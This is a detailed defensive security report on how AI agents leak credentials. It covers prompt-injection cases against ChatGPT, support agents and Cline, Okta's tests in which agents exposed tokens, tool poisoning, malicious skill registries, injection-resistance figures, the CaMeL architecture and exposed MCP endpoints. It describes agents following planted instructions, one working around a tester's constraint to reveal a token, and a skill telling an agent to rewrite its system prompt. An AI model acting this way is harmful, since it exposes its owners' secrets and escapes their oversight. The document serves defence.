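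Daily AI Bites' *Your AI Agent Just Stole Your Passwords* claims that these attacks worked every time and that the three companies fixed nothing. The article is unsigned and sensational, and it dates the findings to 30 April but lists press coverage from 16 April, so both claims deserve little weight.

In August 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated a theft through a shared document, targeting ChatGPT with access to the victim's Google Drive. The document contained hidden text, and when the victim asked for a summary, the model instead searched the Drive for API keys and put what it found in the address of an image. OpenAI blocked that route after Zenity reported it. Such an attack may not need a request from the victim. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data with no user interaction.

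In the examples so far, the agent's own environment or its user's files held the secrets. A researcher at Trend Micro examined agents connected to company databases. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, describes a support agent that reads a customer's ticket, follows the instructions in it, and posts every authentication token from the production database in a public comment thread. The agent uses only approved tools and its own service account. The company's other defences don't register the theft:

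- The web firewall looks for hostile code, and the ticket is plain text.
- The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, but the agent has permission to reach the database.
- The database's access rules decide which tables the agent may read, and the agent has a legitimate need for the table.
- The audit log shows routine operations.

Keeping the database password in a vault doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't need the agent to reveal it. The agent only has to run a query and repeat the result.

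The demonstration was practical because of a widely used MCP server for Postgres databases, hosted on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. The server was advertised as read-only, but a published flaw let queries get around this. Users had downloaded it more than 100,000 times. Trend Micro reported the flaw to Docker in January 2026, and the package disappeared from the site soon afterwards. Park says deployments that connect the server to an agent that reads strangers' text are one ticket away from compromise, but the download count doesn't show how many companies have one. In a separate test, hidden text in a picture of a passport got agents to leak other customers' records. Park tried it on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and reports full or partial success against nearly every vendor.

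Okta's most detailed tests of OpenClaw didn't inject instructions through content, though its tests are often cited alongside work that did. In one, Kirk and Daly asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent put its whole credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, into the email field, though nothing on the page had asked for them. The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model that its makers built without the usual safety training, so the result is weak evidence about leading models. It does show that an agent can leak credentials through a form field even when nobody is attacking it.

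Another Okta test assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to give the agent orders. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had access to the owner's stored passwords. The testers expected it to resist sending a login token over Telegram, so they asked it to retrieve the token without showing it in the chat. The agent displayed the token in a window on the owner's computer. After a reset cleared its context, the testers told it to take a screenshot and post it in the chat, and it did. In the table, a chat account therefore counts as a trusted input only while the owner alone controls it.

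In another test, the agent handed over a refresh token for a Gmail account when asked, then warned that the token was now at risk and needed replacing. But some Claude-based agents recognised suspicious requests, stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation, and in one case refused to write code that would have exposed the live credentials in their context.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

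All of these are demonstrations, but at least one similar theft has probably happened for real. In February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that a specially written issue title could take over the agent that sorted issues for Cline, a popular coding assistant, and give an attacker a way to reach Cline's publishing tokens. About a week later, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm that installed OpenClaw on users' machines.

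Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. This suggests growing interest in such attacks, but it doesn't show how often they steal credentials. Estimating that would require knowing how often agents encounter injected text, how often they follow it, and how often they have access to both a secret and a way to send it out. Laboratory tests measure only how often agents follow injected text.

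Published lists of incidents also tend to include crimes that didn't involve injection. Daily AI Bites counts the April 2026 breach at the hosting company Vercel as an agent attack, but describes no agent that followed injected instructions. It also includes thieves who used Claude Code to collect credentials. The thieves were running the agent themselves, so better resistance to injection wouldn't have stopped them.

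### Training the model to resist

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that the danger of injected instructions comes from tools that bring untrusted data to a model with access to the user's data and permissions. Developers can train a model on examples of injected text so that it learns to ignore such text, as Google DeepMind did with its Gemini models. According to SecurityWeek, the company keeps looking for new attacks and then training the model not to respond to them.

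Anthropic and OpenAI publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat covered Anthropic's figures from February 2026, Digital Applied (2026) covered the June figures, and The Decoder covered the figures for the later Claude Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German consultancy ctsd, gives the September results, and Cross gives the October results.

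| Model | Setting | Successful attacks | Attempts and adaptation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | Up to 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | Up to 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
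| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 2.09% | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 0.41% | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | Unclear | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security company Gray Swan | 2.0% | After 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, test unnamed | 4.8% | Unclear | ctsd |
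| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection, test unnamed | 8.5% | Unclear | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Unclear | Cross |

Resistance has improved. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. But the table can't be read as a ranking, because Opus 5 alone has three different scores, and Opus 4.8 fell short of the older Opus 4.6's perfect score in coding, probably because the later test was harder.

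OpenAI's highest resistance figure, 99.99 percent for both GPT-6 models, is for direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user. The figure for indirect injection is the relevant one for credential theft through a stranger's web page or issue. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same gap for an earlier model, which had few failures in direct chat and more when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

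Adaptation matters because a real attacker can study a defence and rewrite the text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second*, written in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. A low figure from a fixed set of old attacks is therefore weak evidence. Fable 5's 0.41 percent is stronger evidence because the attackers in that test did adapt.

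The number of attempts also matters, since anyone can file many issues or send many emails. In the graphical test of Opus 4.6, one attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If each further attempt had the same independent chance, the success rate would have passed 90 percent after 12 attempts and been practically 100 percent by the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, so attacks must have been much harder in some scenarios than in others. An owner doesn't know in advance whether their own agent resembles the easier or the harder scenarios. Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't prove immunity either. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent.

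These results are also a little old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from 17 November. Readers shouldn't apply the figures above to these models or to Google's Gemini 4. The Fable 5.2 card has a section on injection, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists in an outline. Owners should look in the relevant card for the setting closest to their own agent, and check whether the attackers adapted and how many attempts they had.

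### Filtering the input

A classifier is a separate model that scans content for malicious instructions before or while the agent reads it. Google combines classifiers with model training and safeguards elsewhere in the system, and says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. The evidence supports this modest claim. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

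A classifier has to decide from the wording whether a passage is an instruction, which is just as hard for it as for the model it protects. "Please restart the server and paste the output here" could be a normal line in a bug report or the start of an attack. A classifier strict enough to block such attacks will also block honest reports. Classifiers are still worth having where the owner can't remove any of the three conditions, and a detection can warn the owner of an attempted attack, but they don't justify leaving a production key within the agent's reach.

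### Asking the user first

An agent can also ask the user for approval before it acts. Approval works best when the agent is about to send data out, because the request can show exactly what it will send and to whom. A request to "run a command" or "read a file" gives the user much less to judge. Even a good request stops being useful if the user sees fifty a day and approves them out of habit.

Permanent approvals are riskier, since they apply to situations the user never considered. In another of Okta's tests, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could retrieve a Wi-Fi password and send it to an attacker over Telegram because the user had once chosen "always allow" for certain items in the Mac's password store.

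The approval mechanism can also fail if an attacker can supply the approval. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Any other browser add-on could trigger some of the assistant's built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because the assistant didn't check that a click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking", because the reading then happened silently.

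### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The most thorough defence changes the agent's design so that injected text can't choose its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

Suppose a user asks the agent to email the latest invoice to the accountant and mention the total. The first model receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds the newest invoice, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against the owner's rules. The labels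 are called capabilities and are related to the ones Hardy proposed for the Tymshare compiler, since the right to use a piece of data travels with the data.

If the invoice contains an instruction to send the user's API keys to a stranger, the second model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong total. It can't add a step to the program or change the recipient, however persuasive the text is. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with this guarantee, while an undefended agent completed 84 percent.

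The guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, not the truth of what the agent reports, so a hostile invoice can still produce a false total. Somebody also has to write rules strict enough to stop a leak without requiring approval for everything else. The design suits jobs whose steps are known from the request. Debugging isn't one of them, because the agent decides which file to open next based on what it has just read. For issue 212, the first model could plan to fetch the issue and run the tests, but it couldn't plan the repair without seeing the bug.

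## Vetting skills, plugins and tool servers before installing them

CaMeL stops injected text from determining an agent's actions, but only if the program around the models is trustworthy, and an extension can be part of that program. Attacking through a malicious extension is also easier than planting text in an issue, because the owner installs the extension on purpose and often gives it a key. How carefully an owner needs to check an extension depends on what it runs and whose permissions it has.

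### What each kind of extension can reach

The table covers five kinds of extension. MCP servers have two rows because their reach depends on where they run.

| Kind | What runs | Whose rights it has | Does theft need the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill text | Nothing by itself; the model reads the text and calls tools | Those of the agent's tools | Yes, the model has to follow the text |
| Script bundled with a skill | An ordinary program that the agent or the user starts | The user account's | Only to start the script |
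| Plugin | Code inside the agent program | The agent program's, including access to its memory | No |
| MCP server on the same machine | A separate program, usually started by the agent | Usually the user account's | No |
| MCP server elsewhere | A program on the provider's computer | The provider's, plus those of any token the owner supplies | Not for that token, but yes for other secrets |
| Repository settings | Text for the model, and sometimes commands or MCP servers that the agent program starts | The user account's | Yes for text, no for commands |

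A plugin can steal a key without involving the model because it runs inside the agent program, which holds the model provider's key outside the context window. The plugin can read the key from memory or from the settings file, then send it away over its own network connection. The user sees no tool call to approve, and the model receives no instruction it could refuse, so making the model more resistant to prompt injection does not prevent the theft.

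VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-checking service, describes a harmless plugin that shows how much a plugin can see. It runs before every tool call to record the files the agent writes, and before every request to the model to add security advice to the context. The plugin's own code includes a list of key files that it never uploads, but another plugin with the same access could leave that list out.

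MCP servers are harder to generalise about because some run locally and others remotely. Many run on the user's own machine, where they can read the same files as a skill's script. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills, which run locally with the user's privileges, with MCP servers, whose code it describes as running on separately administered servers. A remote server can't open the user's files, but it holds whatever token the owner gave it and receives everything the agent sends it. The descriptions of its tools also enter the context window, so they can carry injected instructions.

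Developers can easily overlook repository settings because they have only opened a project and haven't installed anything. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reports on agents that acted on a planted AGENTS.md, the file where projects keep notes for coding agents. Settings can also define hooks, commands that the agent program runs automatically at fixed points, such as after each tool call. One malicious skill that Liu and colleagues found used hooks to send the results of the agent's tool calls to an outside server. Another came with a settings file that connected the agent to an MCP server in the attacker's workspace. When an agent asks whether to trust a folder, the developer should treat it as a request to install software.

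### Campaigns from 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated theft through a tool description, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. It built an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers and wrote instructions into the tool's description. The agent followed them, read the user's private key and MCP settings, and passed the contents to the server as an extra argument. Nobody lost real credentials, but the demonstration showed that a tool's description, and not only its code, can harm an agent.

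Within weeks of OpenClaw's rise in January 2026, criminals were publishing malicious skills on ClawHub, its skill registry. They disguised the skills as finance trackers, social media tools and updaters. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) explains that the skills included "setup" instructions for users to download and run an outside program. On Macs, this program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies, stored logins and cryptocurrency wallets. The skill files contained almost no code, so antivirus programs did not flag them.

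Counts of malicious ClawHub skills vary widely. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, relate that Koi Research, which named the campaign ClawHavoc, found 341 among 2,857 skills and later raised the count to 824. The highest common figure, at least 1,184, seems to come from Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, by a Chinese antivirus company. The counts differ for several reasons:

- ClawHub was growing, and attackers uploaded skills in batches. VirusTotal attributed 314 malicious skills to one publisher and said the number was still rising.
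- Some counts cover what was on the site on one day, while Antiy's appears to cover everything ever uploaded.
- Attackers republish the same skill under new names. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts each copy separately.
- The standard of proof varies. Snyk's report gives only 76 malicious skills, because it includes only those that its team confirmed by hand, and the team didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged.

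The count of malicious skills was still changing in November, when *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis. None of these figures measures how many people lost credentials.

In August 2026 the security company Zenity described a slower campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, attackers copied real skills under almost identical names, left the copies harmless while the install counts grew, and then added instructions to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database logins and access tokens. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity stresses that this is the number of downloads, not victims. One person or build server can install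 a skill many times, and some installs presumably happened before the attackers added the instructions.

In November 2026, attackers put malicious code in genuine releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's library for building agents. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud, its Azure DevOps service and GitHub's build system. The code ran whenever Python started, so a developer could lose credentials without running an agent. A later section covers how stolen publishing rights spread malicious code.

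At the end of that month, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reported research by the security company AIR, which found fake Claude Code skills and plugins carrying a Windows password stealer in 487 GitHub repositories. Like the ClawHub counts, the repository count measures how widely the attackers published, and one popular repository could do more damage than hundreds that nobody visits.

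### How common malicious skills are

Liu and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure how common malicious skills are. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two public registries, SkillsMP and skills.rest, and used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each of these in a sealed container with fake API and SSH keys and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 skills that showed warning signs. They called a skill malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious, and they sought further evidence on nine skills on which they disagreed. The final count was 157 malicious skills, or 0.16 percent of the collection. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them, each imitating a different brand.

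The true rate is probably higher, because each test lasted at most 60 seconds and the team set a high bar for proof. The researchers checked by hand a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9 percent were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for the rest, there were about 78 more malicious skills, which would raise the rate to 0.24 percent.

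A much larger group, 93.2 percent of the sample, contained "dormant triggers" that never activated during the test, according to the paper. If all these skills were malicious, the overall rate of malicious skills would be about 4 percent. But the paper doesn't establish that they were, and code that waits for a condition is common in legitimate software. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were not tested in the sandbox.

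Other studies give rates from under 1% to almost 20%. *MalSkills* (2026) tests a detection tool on about 150,000 skills from seven registries. Palmer's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026) reports a count by the antivirus company ESET. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gives the October figures for skills that people and programs submitted to the service.

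| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Sandbox test and two reviewers |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% | Detection tool, then manual review |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | ClawHub's automated verdict |
| ESET, in Palmer | 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.33% | ESET's blocking |
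| Koi Research, in Koc and colleagues | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Koi's audit |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% | VirusTotal's analysis |

VirusTotal's 18.5 percent can't be compared directly with Liu's 0.16 percent. Liu and colleagues tried to collect everything on two registries, whereas VirusTotal analysed submitted files, and people are more likely to submit files that worry them. VirusTotal also counts skills whose instructions only distort an answer or promote a service, while Liu and colleagues required evidence of deliberate abuse, usually from running the skill. Timing also matters when comparing Koi's audit with the snapshot by Koc and colleagues. Koi's audit took place during the first ClawHub campaign, when a few publishers had flooded a small registry. Koc and colleagues took their snapshot at the end of May, when the registry was over 20 times as large.

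The four lower rates are fairly close despite their different methods, and the SkillsMP study by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, found a similar rate of 0.5 percent. A few malicious skills per thousand is a reasonable working estimate for a large public registry in the first half of 2026, but the rate can rise sharply during a campaign. ESET's count of malicious skills grew from about 600 to more than 3,000 in six months.

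### Why most flagged skills are harmless

When malicious skills are this rare, even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.16 percent of skills are malicious, and that a scanner detects 95 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of harmless skills. Both scanner rates are assumptions for the example. On a registry of 100,000 skills, the scanner would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
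|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Harmless | 1,997 | 97,843 | 99,840 |
| Total | 2,149 | 97,851 | 100,000 |

Only 152 of the 2,149 flagged skills are malicious, or about 7 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(malicious | flagged) = (0.0016 × 0.95) / (0.0016 × 0.95 + 0.9984 × 0.02) ≈ 0.07

A flagged skill is about 44 times as likely to be malicious as a random one, and there is usually another skill for the same job, so it would be a mistake for a user to ignore the flag even though it is wrong 93 percent of the time. A registry, however, needs people or a second, different test to review the flags, because automatically deleting every flagged skill would remove 13 harmless ones for each malicious one.

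The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95 to 100 percent would barely change the 7 percent of flags that are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the scanner could flag only about one harmless skill in 650. The result also depends heavily on where the skills come from. On VirusTotal's submissions, where 18.5 percent were malicious, about 92 percent of the same imaginary scanner's flags would be correct. A company that quotes such a figure from its own test set may be reporting it accurately, but a much larger share of flags will be false alarms when its customers scan an ordinary registry.

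Real scanners can do worse than the imaginary one. *MalSkillBench* (2026) compares scanners on a test set in which about half the skills are malicious. Sentry's scanner caught 98.4 percent of the malicious skills, but its published error counts imply that it also flagged about 23 percent of the harmless ones. If 0.16 percent of skills were malicious, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. Another scanner, Skill Security Scan, caught only 8.7 percent of the malicious skills. Harmless skills in a test set may be harder to judge than those on a registry, so these rates may not apply exactly to a registry.

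### What scanners disagree about

Running several scanners helps less than it might seem, because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues, from OpenClaw and Nvidia, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in bundled files, a static analyser searches for risky patterns in code and text, and Nvidia's SkillSpector checks whether a skill's instructions give the agent too much power. Of the skills that received any flag, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one scanner.

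Agreement between the scanners was a poor sign of malice, at least by ClawHub's own judgement. There were 468 skills that all three scanners flagged, but SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, so at least 454 of the 468 received a milder verdict. ClawHub's judgement isn't independent evidence, since a language model makes it after seeing the scanners' results. VirusTotal's better score, 150 of the 206, partly reflects this.

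ClawHub also labelled 25,504 skills, 38 percent of the total, "suspicious". Many may deserve a warning because they have broad access, but users who see one on more than a third of all skills will soon stop reading the warnings.

Some legitimate skills contain code that looks like an attack. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) cites Anthropic's official skills for Office documents, which include a script that loads extra code into another program to get around a sandbox restriction. A scanner that always blocked this technique would block Anthropic's skills, but if it allowed the technique because of the explanation in the file, an attacker could include the same explanation in a malicious skill.

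Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, got test skills past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh, usually with less than an hour's work. It concludes that no scanner can reliably detect malicious skills and strongly discourages using public marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings. *MalSkills* supports part of this argument, since 262 of its 400 confirmed malicious skills were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that said they already ran security checks. But *MalSkills* is itself about a scanner, and human reviewers confirmed 65 percent of that scanner's flags.

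Scanners help find careless attackers and repeated campaigns. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the 85 skills from one publisher shared 26 identical lines, which a registry could easily search for. Scanners protect much less against an attacker who can test a skill privately until it passes. The 95 percent detection rate in the example doesn't apply to such an attacker, so a clean result should never be the only reason to install something.

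### Vetting an extension before installing it

The steps below take perhaps an hour for a small skill and much longer for a large plugin. A company can keep an approved list, which Trail of Bits recommends, so that only one person has to vet each extension. An individual can save time by installing fewer extensions.

**Checking the publisher** can give the owner a reason to reject an extension, but it can't show that the extension is safe. The owner should reach the extension through a link on the publisher's own site or established repository, since a registry search may show a look-alike first. The account's age and other work are useful evidence, but install counts aren't, as the skills.sh campaign showed. A genuine publisher can also lose control of its account. Google Cloud warns about hijacked accounts and poisoned updates, and the agent-framework releases had Microsoft's name on them.

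A review should cover a skill's text as well as its scripts. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 84 percent of the problems were in the skill's main instruction file and only 8.5 percent in executable code. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62 percent of the malicious skills it studied, because the attack was written in plain language. Someone who checks only the scripts will miss most of these problems, as well as most of the leaky skills in the SkillsMP study.

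A reviewer should check whether each action in a skill fits its stated purpose. Liu and colleagues found undocumented abilities in 115 of their 157 malicious skills. A workflow skill took credentials from environment variables and sent them to what it called an analytics service. An email skill told the agent to copy every message to an outside address without asking or telling the user. Instructions to keep something from the user are a strong warning sign, as are setup steps that download and run a program. If the skill resembles a well-known one, comparing the two line by line is quick and can settle whether the skill is malicious. One malicious presentation skill differed from the original in three of 487 lines, which sent the user's files to an outside server.

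According to VirusTotal, attackers don't try to hide the instructions in most malicious skills, but in 90 of 6,637 they hid them from anyone reading the file in the usual way. Reviewers should therefore read the raw file to the end instead of the formatted web page. They can first remove invisible characters with a plain script. If a language model reads the file, it should do so in a session with no secrets or tools, because the text may contain instructions for it too.

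An MCP server's tool descriptions need the same review as a skill's text. If the server is remote, the token's owner usually can't inspect the code, so the main protection is to give the server a token with as few permissions as possible. A plugin needs either a full code review or a publisher the owner would trust with every key the agent program holds.

**Reviewers should reject skills that fetch instructions at run time.** A skill can tell the agent to get further instructions from a web address whenever it runs. A reviewer sees only what is at that address during the review, and the publisher can replace it later without changing the skill. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June test in which AIR did this with a harmless skill. AIR itself estimated that the skill reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

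This rule excludes few skills. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* reports that under 1 percent actively seek new instructions from unverified online sources. A skill may still need to fetch data, such as a weather forecast, and the agent should treat that data as untrusted input. If the remote instructions are necessary, the owner can review them and save a copy inside the skill.

**Pinning an exact version** tells the installer to use that version and no other. The safest pin is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the files. A label such as "latest" gives no protection, and some services let a publisher reassign even a version number to different files. The extension's own dependencies need pins as well. A project pinned to an agent-framework release before 1.26.1 would not have installed the two poisoned versions automatically.

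An owner can't pin a remote MCP server to a fixed version, because the provider can change its code or tool descriptions at any time. If the agent program stores a hash of the descriptions, it can detect when they change and ask for approval again, but it can't detect changes to the code this way.

**Before giving an extension a real key, the owner can test it with fake credentials.** The test runs in a separate environment, with the fakes placed wherever the agent would normally keep credentials, as listed in the inventory earlier. The owner should include several ordinary tasks and record every network address the extension contacts. An attempt to send a fake key anywhere except the service it belongs to is enough reason to reject the extension. A later section explains how to mark fake credentials so that their use elsewhere raises an alarm.

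A clean test is weaker evidence than a failed one, since malicious code can wait for a date, a certain project or a second session. Many of the skills in Liu's study contained triggers that never fired in a 60-second run. A test over several days will catch more, but no test can cover every condition.

**Every update needs its own review** because automatic updates replace the files the owner checked with unchecked ones. ESET notes that a developer could make a useful skill malicious for one day and then change it back. The owner should compare each new version with the approved one, looking first at new network addresses, setup steps, dependencies and requests for access. Waiting a week or two before a routine update gives others time to discover a malicious release. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait that long, but they still need a quick review.

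VirusTotal warns that some skills write to the agent's memory or instruction files, where the text can keep influencing the agent after the skill is deleted. Zenity found one with instructions for the agent to change its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill. Owners should therefore check those files after removing an extension and require approval before any skill can change them.

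### What registries check

Registries differ in how much they review. When Liu and colleagues collected skills for their study in January 2026, SkillsMP and skills.rest mainly listed skills that the registries' programs found in public repositories, without vetting them. Both have since removed skills that researchers reported, including all 157 from this study.

ClawHub began scanning skills after its first wave of malware. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub computes a hash of each skill, checks it against VirusTotal's database, and uploads the skill for analysis if there is no match. By May, ClawHub combined the results of three scanners with information about the skill's origin to produce a verdict and a summary card. It also accepts only certain file types, which excludes compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits praises this rule because it removes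 many places to hide malware while inconveniencing honest developers little. Digital signatures, which would let an agent verify who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since, were still only a proposal at that point.

On skills.sh, three outside companies (Gen, Socket and Snyk) audit the listed skills. Socket's audit record for one skill, skills.sh's *virustotal-automation* (2026), shows the date of the check and the exact version examined. A user who installs a later version shouldn't rely on that result. After Zenity's report, Vercel and GitHub took down the malicious skills and repositories within 12 hours. That stopped new installs from those pages, but The Next Web notes that anyone who already had a copy needed to remove it by hand.

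In October 2026 Anthropic transferred the skill standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation that also oversees the Model Context Protocol. The standard describes how to lay out a skill so that different agents can use it. Shared control could make it easier for competing companies to agree on how to sign skills or list the files and network addresses each skill needs. The transfer adds neither feature and doesn't require registries to review uploads. A signature would only identify the publisher, and a list of permissions would protect credentials only if the agent program enforced it.

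## Closing the agent's exposed endpoints

A stranger who can connect directly to an agent could steal all of its keys, even if the owner has vetted every extension. The gateway and many MCP servers accept requests over a network. A few settings determine who can reach them, and the owner can test these settings by trying to connect from outside the network.

### What an outsider can get

MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that catalogues attack methods, reports that a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet in January 2026. The researcher read credentials for connected applications in the settings file, then gained full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated environment where the program ran, by using the chat window to make the agent run its skills. The researcher needed no malware because the control page is designed to give its owner these powers.

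The settings and old transcripts hold many of the credentials in the owner's inventory. An intruder can also use credentials without seeing them, for example by telling the agent to search the owner's mailbox.

OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that the gateway's shared token or password gives full operator access. A program can request narrower rights, but the gateway ignores the restriction when the program logs in with either one. Lending the token to a colleague for one small job therefore gives them full operator access. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

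An MCP server lists its tools for any client it accepts, with each tool's description and inputs. It may also list "resources", which are files or data the client can fetch. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, the internet-scanning company Censys sorted the servers it found in April 2026 by tool name. It counted 1,056 services that appeared to offer database queries and 687 that appeared to offer control of the machine. About 90 had a tool with a name such as "run command".

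A server can also leak credentials that its owner never put in its settings. If a tool fetches any web address it receives, an outsider may be able to direct it to internal services, including the one that issues temporary keys to programs on a rented cloud server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports signs of this fault on 29 of 414 servers tested in July 2026.

### Listening on one machine or on every network

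A program that accepts connections listens on an address and a port, a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the machine. Most computers have several addresses. One is 127.0.0.1, known as loopback or localhost, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Another is reachable from the home or office network, and a rented server usually has one that the whole internet can reach.

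A program listening on loopback accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. One set to listen on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on all the machine's IPv4 addresses. On a laptop at home, this usually exposes the program only to other devices on the Wi-Fi, because the router blocks unrequested traffic from the internet unless someone has set it to forward the port. On a rented server, the same setting can expose the program to the whole internet, so a configuration that was fairly safe at home may be dangerous in the cloud.

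Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a gateway that listens locally by default, while VentureBeat described one that listens on all interfaces. They may be describing different setups. According to the current documentation, the gateway defaults to loopback on an ordinary machine but to 0.0.0.0 (all interfaces) in a container, because a container has its own loopback address and the host could not forward traffic to a program listening there. The host's settings then determine whether outsiders can reach the container.

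Installers can also override a safe default. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) describes a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's tool for deploying OpenClaw agents. NemoClaw set the local model server, which has no login, to listen on all network interfaces. That setting also turned off a check against requests from malicious web pages. An attacker could then add hidden instructions to every conversation by altering the template that turns the agent's messages into model input. As of late August, fixes existed for Mac and Linux but not for Windows.

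### Missing logins and misplaced trust

The first version of the Model Context Protocol did not require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how later versions adopted OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account. But the protocol doesn't enforce OAuth, so a developer can still publish a server with no login.

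Weak default credentials are nearly as bad. Padilla found servers whose tokens were empty or easy to predict. OpenClaw's gateway now won't start if its token is blank or is one of the published example values, which people tend to copy with the rest of the example.

An endpoint that requires a login may still have flaws in how the login works. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of the flaws could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. They could test only servers that let new client programs register automatically, so the result may not hold for other OAuth servers.

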